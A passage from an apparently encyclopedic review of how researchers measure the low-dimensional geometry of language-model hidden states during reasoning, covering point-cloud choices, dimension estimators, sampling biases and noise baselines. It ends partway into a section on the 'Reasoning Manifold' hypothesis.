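# Low-dimensional geometry of internal activations during correct reasoning in large language models

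## Hidden states, reasoning trajectories and the meanings of "low-dimensional"

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Current models usually write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer a mathematics problem. To choose each word, the network computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied the geometry of these activations during reasoning and reported that they occupy far fewer dimensions than each list has numbers. Researchers disagree about whether correct reasoning is special in this respect. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because they collect different sets of activations and mean different things by "low-dimensional".

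### From tokens to hidden states

The network is nearly always a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector, or token embedding, for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token position, and the number of entries in it is the ambient dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses four open models of roughly seven to eight billion parameters, each with 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096.

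A layer adds something to the hidden state and leaves the rest in place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Here $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which gathers information only from position $i$ and the positions before it, and $m_i^l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

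The hidden states for an answer therefore form an array indexed by layer, token and feature. A 500-token solution from one of the 32-layer models produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. The states at one layer, taken in the order in which the model generated the tokens, form a trajectory. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a discrete curve $\gamma = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ of $n$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the ambient dimension. If the model always picks the most likely token, a prompt determines exactly one curve at each layer. If it samples at random, the same prompt can produce different curves, and some may end in the right answer while others don't.

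A trajectory need not include the hidden state at every token. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had three variants of Llama 3.1 8B write solutions in numbered steps, and recorded only the states just before each "Step" marker and just before the final-answer marker. A five-step solution therefore gives six points instead of a few hundred.

### What goes into the point cloud

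Dimension, in the sense used here, is a property of a set of points (a point cloud), not of a single hidden state. Researchers have to choose which points to include.

One option is to estimate dimension from the hidden states at every token of a single answer. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each layer, with answers of up to 15,000 tokens, and then combines the results from different prompts. Each estimate describes how freely the state varies while the model works through one problem. Relating these estimates to correctness requires comparing them between answers, and Ma and colleagues did not use answer labels when they computed theirs.

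Researchers can also pool tokens from many answers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) combines hidden states from 50 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with at most 30 generated tokens per question. This gives at most 1,500 points per layer, and their variation mixes differences between questions with differences between moments in one solution. Thirty tokens cover only a sentence or two of working, so the points mostly describe how solutions begin.

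Sun and colleagues instead compare hidden states at matching step boundaries. The states just before "Step 3" in many solutions, for example, can be used to see where correct and incorrect solutions lie in activation space after the same number of steps. The method needs answers with recognisable steps, but the instruction-tuned model wrote "Step" headings in 64.5% of its GSM8K responses even without a formatting instruction.

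*REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) averages the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer, so that each answer becomes one point per layer. It then labels each point correct or incorrect by whether the answer exactly matches the reference. This method suits the question of whether correct answers, as a group, occupy a region of their own, but averaging discards the order of the hidden states. The average can also be far from every hidden state that went into it, just as the average of points spread around a circle is at the centre.

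Independent evidence supports averaging hidden states across tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had Qwen3-14B describe scenes from captions, and checked whether captions of similar-looking images produced similar hidden states. The average over 128 generated tokens did better on this test than the state at any single token. But if averages capture a text's subject this well, much of the shape of a set of averaged states may come from the subjects of the questions, which is a drawback when studying correctness.

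*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) leaves out the written reasoning altogether. It uses one hidden state per question, taken at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

The choice of which activations to treat as points can change the measured dimension as well as its interpretation. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the tokens of one long prompt give a dimension on the order of 10, whereas the last tokens of many prompts typically give one on the order of 40. They also found that shuffling the tokens within a prompt raised the dimension of that prompt's cloud of points, while earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which they cite, found that shuffling lowers the dimension of the last-token cloud. Their explanation is that the tokens of one coherent text share a subject, which keeps their cloud compact until shuffling disrupts it, while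 a cloud of last tokens mainly reflects the variety of the whole collection. These were ordinary prompts rather than chains of thought, but there is no obvious reason why the same problem would not apply to reasoning. A claim that reasoning "has dimension 8" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which points were measured.

### Three claims that share a word

Suppose everyone agreed on the cloud. "Low-dimensional" could still mean at least three things.

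"Low-dimensional" could mean that the hidden states lie in or near a flat subspace. Each state is then close to a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, usually after subtracting the mean of all the states. The natural measure is a linear effective dimension, such as the number of principal components (directions ranked by the variance they carry) needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance.

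"Low-dimensional" could mean that the states lie on a manifold, a space that may curve but looks flat close up and has a fixed number of local dimensions. For example, the Earth's surface curves through three-dimensional space, but two coordinates locate any point on it. The number of local coordinates is the intrinsic dimension, which researchers usually estimate from the distances between neighbouring points.

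"Low-dimensional" could also mean that a few directions in the hidden state are enough to predict whether the answer is right. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that in its simplest form multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. A successful probe shows which directions carry information about correctness, but it doesn't measure how widely the states spread in other directions.

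The literature doesn't keep these apart very well. Masoomi and colleagues count principal components and describe the count as a measure of "intrinsic dimensionality", while Ma and colleagues use the same phrase for an estimate from neighbour distances. The two can differ enormously. A point on an ordinary circle is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$: one number, the angle, locates it, yet the circle needs a flat plane of two dimensions to hold it. Now lengthen the list to

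$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \dots, \cos 2000\theta, \sin 2000\theta)$$

The angle still determines every point, so this is still a closed curve of intrinsic dimension 1. But when the angles are spread evenly, the variance is spread equally over 4,000 directions, and no low-dimensional flat subspace holds more than a small fraction of it. If right and wrong answers also fall at random around the curve, no probe can tell them apart, and only the manifold claim is true of the three.

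Each of the other claims can also hold without the rest. If a cloud of points fills a ball in all 4,096 dimensions and an answer is correct exactly when the first coordinate is positive, one direction separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, but the cloud is not low-dimensional in any other sense. If the points instead lie along two straight lines that cross in a plane, with correct and incorrect answers scattered at random, they occupy a flat two-dimensional subspace. They do not form a manifold, because the area around the crossing point never looks like a single line or sheet, even close up.

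Milder cases occur in real models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages traced a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe predicted the count from individual hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The representation of the count therefore has six dimensions if one counts the principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance, but only one if one counts either the local dimensions of the curve or the directions the probe needs. Gurnee and colleagues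 warn that the probe's success does not mean the model represents the count along a straight line.

The number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark is a similar case with an explicit formula. In GPT-J, an older open model, they fitted the hidden state for an integer $a$ between 0 and 99 as a matrix times a nine-entry vector containing $a$ itself and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. The fitted states lie on a curve parameterized by $a$ alone, within a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions.

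The days of the week are a third example of how easily one can assume a manifold. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days lie in order around a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. But seven days give only seven clusters, and a smooth ring can always be drawn through seven points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for states between the clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time to a sentence moved the state for its weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. When they moved an early-layer state around the ring at constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. These results leave the flat-subspace claim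 largely intact, but the continuous ring seems to be the analysts' interpolation between the clusters.

### The manifold hypothesis

Most discussion of manifolds in hidden states draws on the manifold hypothesis, an older and more general claim that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. The hypothesis developed alongside manifold learning, a family of methods for finding such structure. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) cites a 2005 survey by Cayton for the view that all these methods assume it. By the time Bengio, Courville and Vincent wrote *Representation Learning* (2012), it was a standard way to think about what neural networks learn. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) give the kind of example that makes the hypothesis plausible: pictures of one object under changing light and camera angle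 contain many pixels, but only a few physical quantities vary. Hidden states have no known set of physical quantities like this behind them, so the hypothesis needs separate evidence in their case.

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can wind without limit, so saying that a cloud of points lies on a manifold rules out nothing unless the manifold is constrained. Fefferman and colleagues therefore set limits in advance on the manifold's dimension, volume and reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it, so a tightly folded manifold has a small reach. Their algorithm then decides whether a manifold within roughly those limits fits the data. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) calls such results not yet useful in practice, because one rarely knows what limits to set.

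On reasoning in language models, researchers have come down in four places:

- Correct reasoning has a low-dimensional region of its own, which Li and colleagues call the "Reasoning Manifold", and errors stray from it.
- All generation is low-dimensional, right or wrong; Ma and colleagues often find fewer than ten dimensions, and fewer dimensions do not reliably go with better reasoning.
- Correctness shows in the path taken or in a few directions, as Sun and colleagues argue from solutions that start out alike and separate in their late steps.
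- Activations do not form a manifold at all, a view that draws on Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, who rejected the hypothesis for the input embeddings of four models and argue that the irregularities can persist into the output.

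## How the dimension of a set of activations is estimated

Most of these views rely on estimators, procedures that take a point cloud and return a single number for its dimension. Linear measures are based on how the cloud's variance is spread across directions. Neighbour-based estimators use distances between nearby points to estimate the intrinsic dimension. Results can differ greatly even within one family. For one simple cloud described below, three standard linear measures return 4, 128 and 3,277. In the formulas that follow, $D$ is the ambient dimension, $d$ is the intrinsic dimension and $N$ is the number of points.

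### Measures of variance

Linear measures start from principal component analysis, which arranges the hidden states as a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns and subtracts each column's average from that column. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix, and the variances along them are the corresponding eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$. Every linear measure reduces these eigenvalues to one number.

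The simplest method counts how many components it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 90%. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the cumulative shares are 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so a 90% threshold gives a dimension of 4 and an 80% threshold gives 3. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) describes several other cut-offs. Kaiser's rule keeps only the eigenvalues above their mean, which is 2 here, so it gives a dimension of 1. A softer version keeps those above 70% of the mean and gives 2. The estimate for these eigenvalues can therefore be anything from 1 to 4, depending on the cut-off.

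The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $k$. For eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is $64/22$, or about 2.9.

Effective rank also avoids a threshold. It turns the eigenvalues into shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, computes the entropy of those shares (a measure of how evenly they spread), and takes the exponential:

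$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The example gives shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and an effective rank of $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4.

Some papers use singular values in these formulas instead of eigenvalues. This gives a larger result, because the singular values of the centred table are, up to a constant factor, the square roots of the eigenvalues and are therefore more even. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes effective rank this way, which would raise the 3.4 to 3.8. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) does the same with the participation ratio, which would raise the 2.9 to 3.7. The difference is small with four eigenvalues, but with thousands of very unequal ones the result can be several times larger.

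The three measures can also give completely different values for the same set of points. The table shows their values for the small example and for two artificial clouds of points in 4,096 dimensions.

| Eigenvalues | Components for 90% | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Half the variance in one direction, the rest spread evenly over 4,095 others | 3,277 | 4.0 | 128 |
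| The $k$-th eigenvalue proportional to $1/k$, for $k$ up to 4,096 | 1,683 | 48 | 431 |

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it. If one direction accounts for at least half the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 4, however the rest is distributed. The component count depends mostly on the long tail of small eigenvalues. Both measures are valid, but "an effective dimension of 4" means little without the formula. A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers barely affects any of the three measures if it carries only a tiny share of the variance.

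Linear measures count a curved sheet as having more dimensions than it has local coordinates. One remedy is to run principal component analysis separately on the neighbourhood of each point, where the sheet is nearly flat. This works if the analyst sets the threshold and the neighbourhood size well. Binnie and colleagues tested it on 625 points from a 12-dimensional curved surface in 72 dimensions. The estimate was 12.0 with settings tuned to that surface, but 7.5 and 20.4 with two other settings, chosen because they worked best across the whole benchmark. Analysts can't tune the settings this way for hidden states, because the true dimension is unknown.

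### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Neighbour-based estimators infer dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the search radius. When points are spread evenly, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in a $d$-dimensional region.

The two most common estimators for hidden states are the maximum-likelihood estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004 and TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues proposed in 2017. Schulte and Rügamer derive both from one assumption: close to any given point $x$, the data are independent draws spread at a constant density $\rho$ over a flat $d$-dimensional patch. The expected number of points within distance $r$ of $x$ is then

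$$\rho\, \omega_d\, r^d$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1.

Let $T_i$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and take $T_k$ as given. Under the assumption, the $k-1$ closer neighbours fall uniformly at random inside the ball of radius $T_k$. The chance that any given one of them lies within a fraction $u$ of that radius is the ratio of two volumes, each multiplied by the density $\rho$. The density cancels from $\rho\,\omega_d (uT_k)^d / (\rho\,\omega_d T_k^d)$, leaving $u^d$. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) works through the same cancellation for TwoNN. Because of this cancellation, these estimators work on a cloud that is dense in one place and sparse in another, as long as the density changes little within a single neighbourhood.

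The rest is ordinary statistics. A variable with $P(U \le u) = u^d$ has probability density $d\,u^{d-1}$. For the $k-1$ observed fractions $u_i = T_i/T_k$, the log-likelihood of a candidate dimension $d$ is therefore

$$\ell(d) = (k-1)\ln d + (d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln u_i$$

up to a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives the Levina–Bickel estimate at $x$:

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}$$

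The version in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* lacks the final inversion, apparently because of a misprint. The estimate from a single point is rough, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 when $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, so analysts combine the estimates from all points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later pointed out that, if one treats the points as independent, the maximum likelihood estimate comes from averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result. Binnie and colleagues find that this helps noticeably when $k$ is small.

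TwoNN is the case $k = 2$. It uses only the ratio $\mu = T_2/T_1$ of each point's distances to its second and first neighbours. Since $T_1/T_2$ falls below $u$ with probability $u^d$, the ratio obeys

$$P(\mu \le t) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1$$

Its logarithm then has an average of $1/d$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

Using only the two nearest neighbours helps because the density then has to be roughly constant only over a very small region. *intRinsic* (2021), a software package for these methods, specifies that this region is on the scale of the distance to the second neighbour.

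If five points have ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.30, the logarithms are 0.020, 0.049, 0.077, 0.140 and 0.262. These add up to 0.548, so the estimated dimension is $5/0.548$, or about 9.1.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The formula overestimates the dimension on average by a factor of $N/(N-1)$, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 7.3. Even if the model's assumptions hold exactly, a 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19. Facco and colleagues recommended plotting $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios at or below each one, and fitting a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. Omitting the largest ratio from the fit, because its $1-F$ is zero, gives a slope of 11.5. With thousands of points, the three calculations converge.

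In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, for example, Janapati and Ji (2024) ran TwoNN on last-token hidden states from 5,000 examples per dataset, a number they chose to keep the estimator stable. If the 5,000 ratios were independent, random error would be only about 1.4% of the estimate. An error bar this narrow is easy to obtain, but it does not measure bias, which is usually the larger worry.

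*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the top performers on test data of the estimators that assume local flatness. But its signal gets weaker as the dimension rises. Half of all ratios fall below $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for a curve, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the estimate depends on distances that mostly differ by about 1% or less, and small violations of the assumptions can obscure such small differences.

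### Looking beyond the nearest neighbours

Using the smallest possible neighbourhood makes TwoNN sensitive to noise. A little noise in every entry of the hidden state thickens a low-dimensional surface, just as a sheet of paper that looks flat from a metre away is three-dimensional at the scale of its fibres. If a point's nearest neighbours are closer than the noise is wide, TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise rather than that of the surface.

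Gride, which Francesco Denti and colleagues published in 2022, repeats the estimate at larger distances. It replaces the ratio of the second to the first neighbour distance with the ratio of the $n_2$-th to the $n_1$-th, $\mu = T_{n_2}/T_{n_1}$. The distribution of this ratio follows from the same uniform-ball argument as before. Let $v = \mu^{-d}$, the share of the larger ball's volume that lies inside the smaller one. The $n_2 - 1$ neighbours inside the larger ball are spread evenly by volume, and $v$ marks the position of the $n_1$-th of them, so its probability density is

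$$g(v) = \frac{v^{\,n_1-1}\,(1-v)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}, \qquad 0 < v < 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is the TwoNN distribution again. For other choices a computer usually has to search for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely.

Analysts usually double both neighbour ranks at each step. Schulte and Rügamer, for example, took last-token states from 10,000 prompts and compared the second neighbour with the first, the fourth with the second, and so on up to the 64th with the 32nd. They plot the six estimates alongside their average, which is the right thing to do because the average alone hides how the estimate changes with scale, the most informative part of Gride. If the estimate stays roughly the same over several doublings, it makes sense to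 talk about the dimension of the cloud. If it keeps drifting, the cloud has a different apparent dimension at each scale, and quoting one number means choosing a scale. The assumption that a neighbourhood is flat and has constant density is also less likely to hold for larger neighbourhoods, so drift can come from curvature or uneven density as well as from noise.

Correlation dimension is older and comes from the study of chaotic systems. It counts pairs. Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the share of all pairs of points that lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. On a $d$-dimensional set, $C(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^d$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so two radii are enough for an estimate:

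$$\hat d = \frac{\ln C(\varepsilon_2) - \ln C(\varepsilon_1)}{\ln \varepsilon_2 - \ln \varepsilon_1}$$

If 0.8% of pairs lie within some distance and 0.1% lie within half that distance, halving the radius divides the count by 8. Since 8 is 2³, the estimated dimension is 3. Unlike the ratio methods, this method pools the counts from all points before computing a slope. Crowded regions contribute most of the close pairs, so they dominate the estimate, and differences in density no longer cancel out.

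### How many points are enough

Any $N$ points lie in a flat subspace of at most $N-1$ dimensions once their mean is subtracted, just as any three points lie in a plane. Fifty averaged answers therefore can't show more than 49 principal components, even if the underlying distribution fills all 4,096 dimensions. A small sample also lowers the participation ratio, though less visibly. A standard result about random matrices implies that $N$ points of pure noise, equally strong in all $D$ directions, have a participation ratio of about $ND/(N+D)$. For 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, this is 446. An analyst could report that the activations use only a ninth of the available dimensions when they actually use all of them, because the sample was too small.

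The problem gets worse if some distortion is acceptable. Binnie and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. As they state it, 5,000 points from a space of any dimension can be mapped into about 1,700 dimensions if each distance may change by up to 20%.

This problem is more serious for neighbour-based estimators. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with $k = 20$. Both estimators underestimated the true dimension, and the error grew dramatically as that dimension rose. Changing $k$ did not eliminate the error. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in ambient spaces of different sizes hardly changed the results, so the error comes from the dimension of the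 data rather than the length of the vectors.

Binnie and colleagues measured the effect in their benchmarks. For points drawn from a 70-dimensional cube, the Levina–Bickel estimator at its best settings returned 37.8 from 625 points, 39.8 from 1,250, 41.6 from 2,500 and 43.2 from 5,000. Each doubling of the sample raised the estimate by less than the one before. Even if every further doubling added another 1.6, reaching 70 would take more than 500 million points. Most of the estimators they tested were accurate up to about six dimensions.

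Estimators that count neighbours give too low a value in high dimensions because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1. The expected number within distance $r$ of the centre is $5{,}000\,r^d$, which reaches 1 at $r = 5{,}000^{-1/d}$. This distance is 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.84 in 50, so the supposedly local neighbourhood extends most of the way to the edge. In 50 dimensions, most points are also close to the edge, since 92% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A neighbourhood around such a point extends outside the ball, where there are no points, so the neighbour count grows more slowly than $r^d$, which lowers the estimated dimension.

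Researchers often respond by calling their estimates lower bounds, which is usually reasonable but not guaranteed to be correct. Binnie and colleagues find that overestimates are common for points sampled from the set of rotations of a space, a set with no edge. They also tested DANCo, an estimator that corrects for sample size by comparing the data with equally large samples from spheres of known dimension. For the 70-dimensional cube, its estimates were between 68 and 71 even with 625 points. But with settings fixed across the benchmark, its estimate for the 12-dimensional curved surface mentioned earlier was about 17 or 18. DANCo's correction helps when the data behave like samples from spheres, and it isn't obvious that hidden states do.

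Another common response is that a biased estimator can still rank clouds correctly, which requires the bias to be the same for each cloud. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the bias differs across the layers of a network, citing a proof that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. A simpler problem in comparing right and wrong answers is that the two groups are rarely the same size. Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions correctly and 625 incorrectly, and both groups of hidden states come from the same 70-dimensional cube. By the figures above, the estimates would be 43.2 for the correct answers and 37.8 for the incorrect ones, a gap due entirely to the sample sizes. This error makes wrong answers look simpler, so it works against the claim that correct reasoning is lower-dimensional, but it would favour that claim for a model that is usually wrong. Drawing a random subset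 of the larger group, so that both have the same number of points, removes this particular artefact. The same applies to estimates made from the tokens of single answers, since a longer answer supplies more points.

Correlation dimension has a well-known ceiling, usually credited to Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle. To estimate a slope at distance $\varepsilon$, there must be at least one pair of points that close. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and if the share of pairs within $\varepsilon$ is $(\varepsilon/L)^d$, where $L$ is the diameter of the cloud, the requirement works out to roughly

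$$d < \frac{2\ln N}{\ln (L/\varepsilon)}$$

If the slope must hold down to distances of a tenth of the diameter, the estimate cannot exceed $2\log_{10}N$. This limit is 5.4 for the 500 tokens of a short answer and 7.4 for 5,000 points. Detecting 20 dimensions would take ten billion points. An estimate of "about five dimensions" from 500 tokens would therefore be close to the highest value the method could have returned.

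Binnie and colleagues object that this argument assumes the count grows like $\varepsilon^d$ all the way up to the full diameter, which is generally false. The objection seems right, so the formula is more a warning than a theorem. The ceiling also depends on the range of distances the analyst requires. If going down to half the diameter is enough, 5,000 points allow an estimate as high as about 25. But a slope measured over so short a range is weak evidence for a scaling law, so a correlation dimension close to $2\log_{10}N$ still deserves suspicion.

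### Tokens are not independent samples

The derivations above assume that the points are independent draws. This approximately holds for last-token states from 5,000 unrelated prompts, one per prompt, but not for the hidden states of a single answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

In many time series, consecutive points are close together because little time has passed. A point's nearest neighbours are then the points just before and after it, so an estimator measures the dimension of the path, which is one, instead of the dimension of the region that the path explores. In 1986, James Theiler proposed the standard remedy, which is to leave out every pair of points separated by fewer than $w$ time steps when computing the correlation dimension. The remaining close pairs come from separate visits to the same place, so they carry information about the region.

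Dependence between states can also push the estimate up. If the states moved along a straight line in equal steps, each point except the two endpoints would be equally far from its predecessor and its successor. The ratio $T_2/T_1$ at these points would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so TwoNN would return infinity for them even though the path is one-dimensional. An estimate from a trajectory is therefore not necessarily a lower bound.

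How much this matters for a language model depends on whether the hidden states of consecutive tokens are nearest neighbours. They may not be, since a comma and the digit after it can have very different hidden states. Researchers can easily check by listing each state's nearest neighbours and measuring how far away they are in the text. When they pool tokens from many answers, they can also check how many of a state's neighbours come from the same answer. If nearly all do, the estimate describes variation within answers, and 1,500 tokens from 50 questions carry much less information about how questions differ than tokens from 1,500 separate questions would. Theiler's remedy can be extended to this case by excluding neighbours from the same answer.

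Repeated tokens also cause a problem. In models that add no position information to the token embeddings, every comma enters the first layer as an identical vector, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero and the ratio is undefined. A layer or two later the copies differ slightly, so the ratio is defined, but a comma's nearest neighbours may still be other commas. At those depths the estimate may depend more on the variety of contexts in which one token appears than on reasoning.

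### Comparison with matched noise

When points are spread evenly across 70 dimensions, their dimension is underestimated at about 40. Some studies of hidden states report fewer than ten dimensions in a space of thousands, and this underestimation doesn't obviously explain so large a gap. However, unequal variances across directions could produce such low estimates even if the activations don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

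Hadfield's calculation suggests how. Draw two independent points from a Gaussian cloud whose variances along $D$ perpendicular directions are $v_1, \dots, v_D$. Their squared distance is $2\sum_k v_k Z_k^2$, where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables. An approximation due to Patnaik replaces this weighted sum with an equally weighted one that has the same mean and variance. The number of terms in the replacement is

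$$\nu = \frac{\left(\sum_k v_k\right)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}$$

which is the participation ratio. If the replacement were exact, the number of points within a small distance $r$ would grow like $r^\nu$, and TwoNN would return roughly $\nu$, although the cloud extends in all $D$ directions.

The argument is heuristic because matching the mean and variance of the distances doesn't ensure a match among the smallest distances, which TwoNN uses. Hadfield also switches from variances to singular values partway through, so the exact constant is unreliable. With enough points, TwoNN does detect the narrow directions. In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, the linear measure is 1.514 and TwoNN returns 1.942, close to the true value of 2. But 1,000 points are very few for a space of thousands of dimensions, where neighbourhoods stay wider than the data's spread along most of the narrow directions.

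A low participation ratio does not by itself show that hidden states lie on a low-dimensional manifold. If the points in the earlier cloud, whose eigenvalues fall off as $1/k$, are Gaussian noise, the cloud extends in all 4,096 directions and has no surface, curve or clusters, but its participation ratio is only 48. If the eigenvalues fall off as $1/k^2$ instead, the ratio is 2.5.

The basic safeguard is therefore to run the same estimator, with the same settings, on noise that has the same number of points and the same covariance as the hidden states, and to repeat this with fresh noise to see how much the result varies. If the noise gives the same dimension as the hidden states, the covariance alone accounts for the estimate. If the hidden states give a clearly lower dimension, they have structure that the covariance misses, such as curvature or clustering, though the comparison doesn't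 show which. An estimate far below the ambient dimension means little without this comparison, because noise with unequal variances usually gives one too.

When there are fewer points than dimensions, or only slightly more, Gaussian noise drawn from the estimated covariance has more uneven sample eigenvalues than the data, so the noise looks too low-dimensional. Multiplying the centred $N \times D$ table on the left by a random $N \times N$ rotation that leaves a column of ones unchanged avoids this problem. The rotation keeps the sample covariance exactly the same and makes each new point a random mixture of all the old ones, which removes most curves and clusters.

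Noise of this kind can't serve as a baseline for the linear measures, because they depend only on the covariance and would give the same result for the noise as for the activations. For these measures, Binnie and colleagues describe a permutation test by Buja and Eyuboglu, which shuffles each column of the table independently and then recomputes the eigenvalues. Shuffling preserves the variance of each entry of the hidden state but removes the correlations between entries. If the shuffled table needs about as many components as the original, the low count comes from a few entries with very large variances, not from correlations between entries.

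A study of correct reasoning needs a separate baseline for each group of answers. Suppose TwoNN estimates a dimension of 9 for correct answers and 12 for incorrect ones, and gives the same estimates for noise matched to each group. The difference between the groups could still be real and might be useful for predicting errors, but it would be a difference in how evenly their variance is spread across directions, and would not show that correct answers lie on a manifold of their own.

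Few studies of hidden states seem to use matched-covariance baselines. Other controls, such as the shuffled prompts of Viswanathan and colleagues, are more common, but shuffling the words changes the covariance of the hidden states along with their other properties, so it can't isolate what the covariance explains. Even matched noise is too weak a baseline for the token-by-token trajectory of a single answer, because the noise points are independent and the trajectory's points are not. A fair baseline for a trajectory also needs each point to depend on the one before it, as in a random walk.

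## The view that correct reasoning has its own low-dimensional region

Li and colleagues made the most direct claim that correct reasoning has a distinctive geometry. Their "Reasoning Manifold" hypothesis, from September 2025, is that the activations for correct answers vary in only a few dimensions and that the activations for errors lie elsewhere. Most of their evidence concerns where the errors lie.

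The idea is plausible for a single problem. Each step of a correct solution must follow from earlier ones, and the last step must give the right answer, while a solution can go wrong in many ways. These constraints remove degrees of freedom, so correct solutions may vary less than failed ones. It is less clear that this holds across a whole benchmark, because correct solutions to different problems also vary with the problems themselves.

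### The REMA procedure

To test the proposal, Li and colleagues built a set of measurements called REMA and applied it to eight open models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which accept images as well as text. The three text-only benchmarks are GSM8K, GPQA (448 multiple-choice science questions written by experts), and 500 competition problems from MATH. The other four use images. MathVista has mathematics problems with figures, VQAv2 has general questions about images, AI2D has questions about school science diagrams, and in SNLI-VE the model judges whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence.

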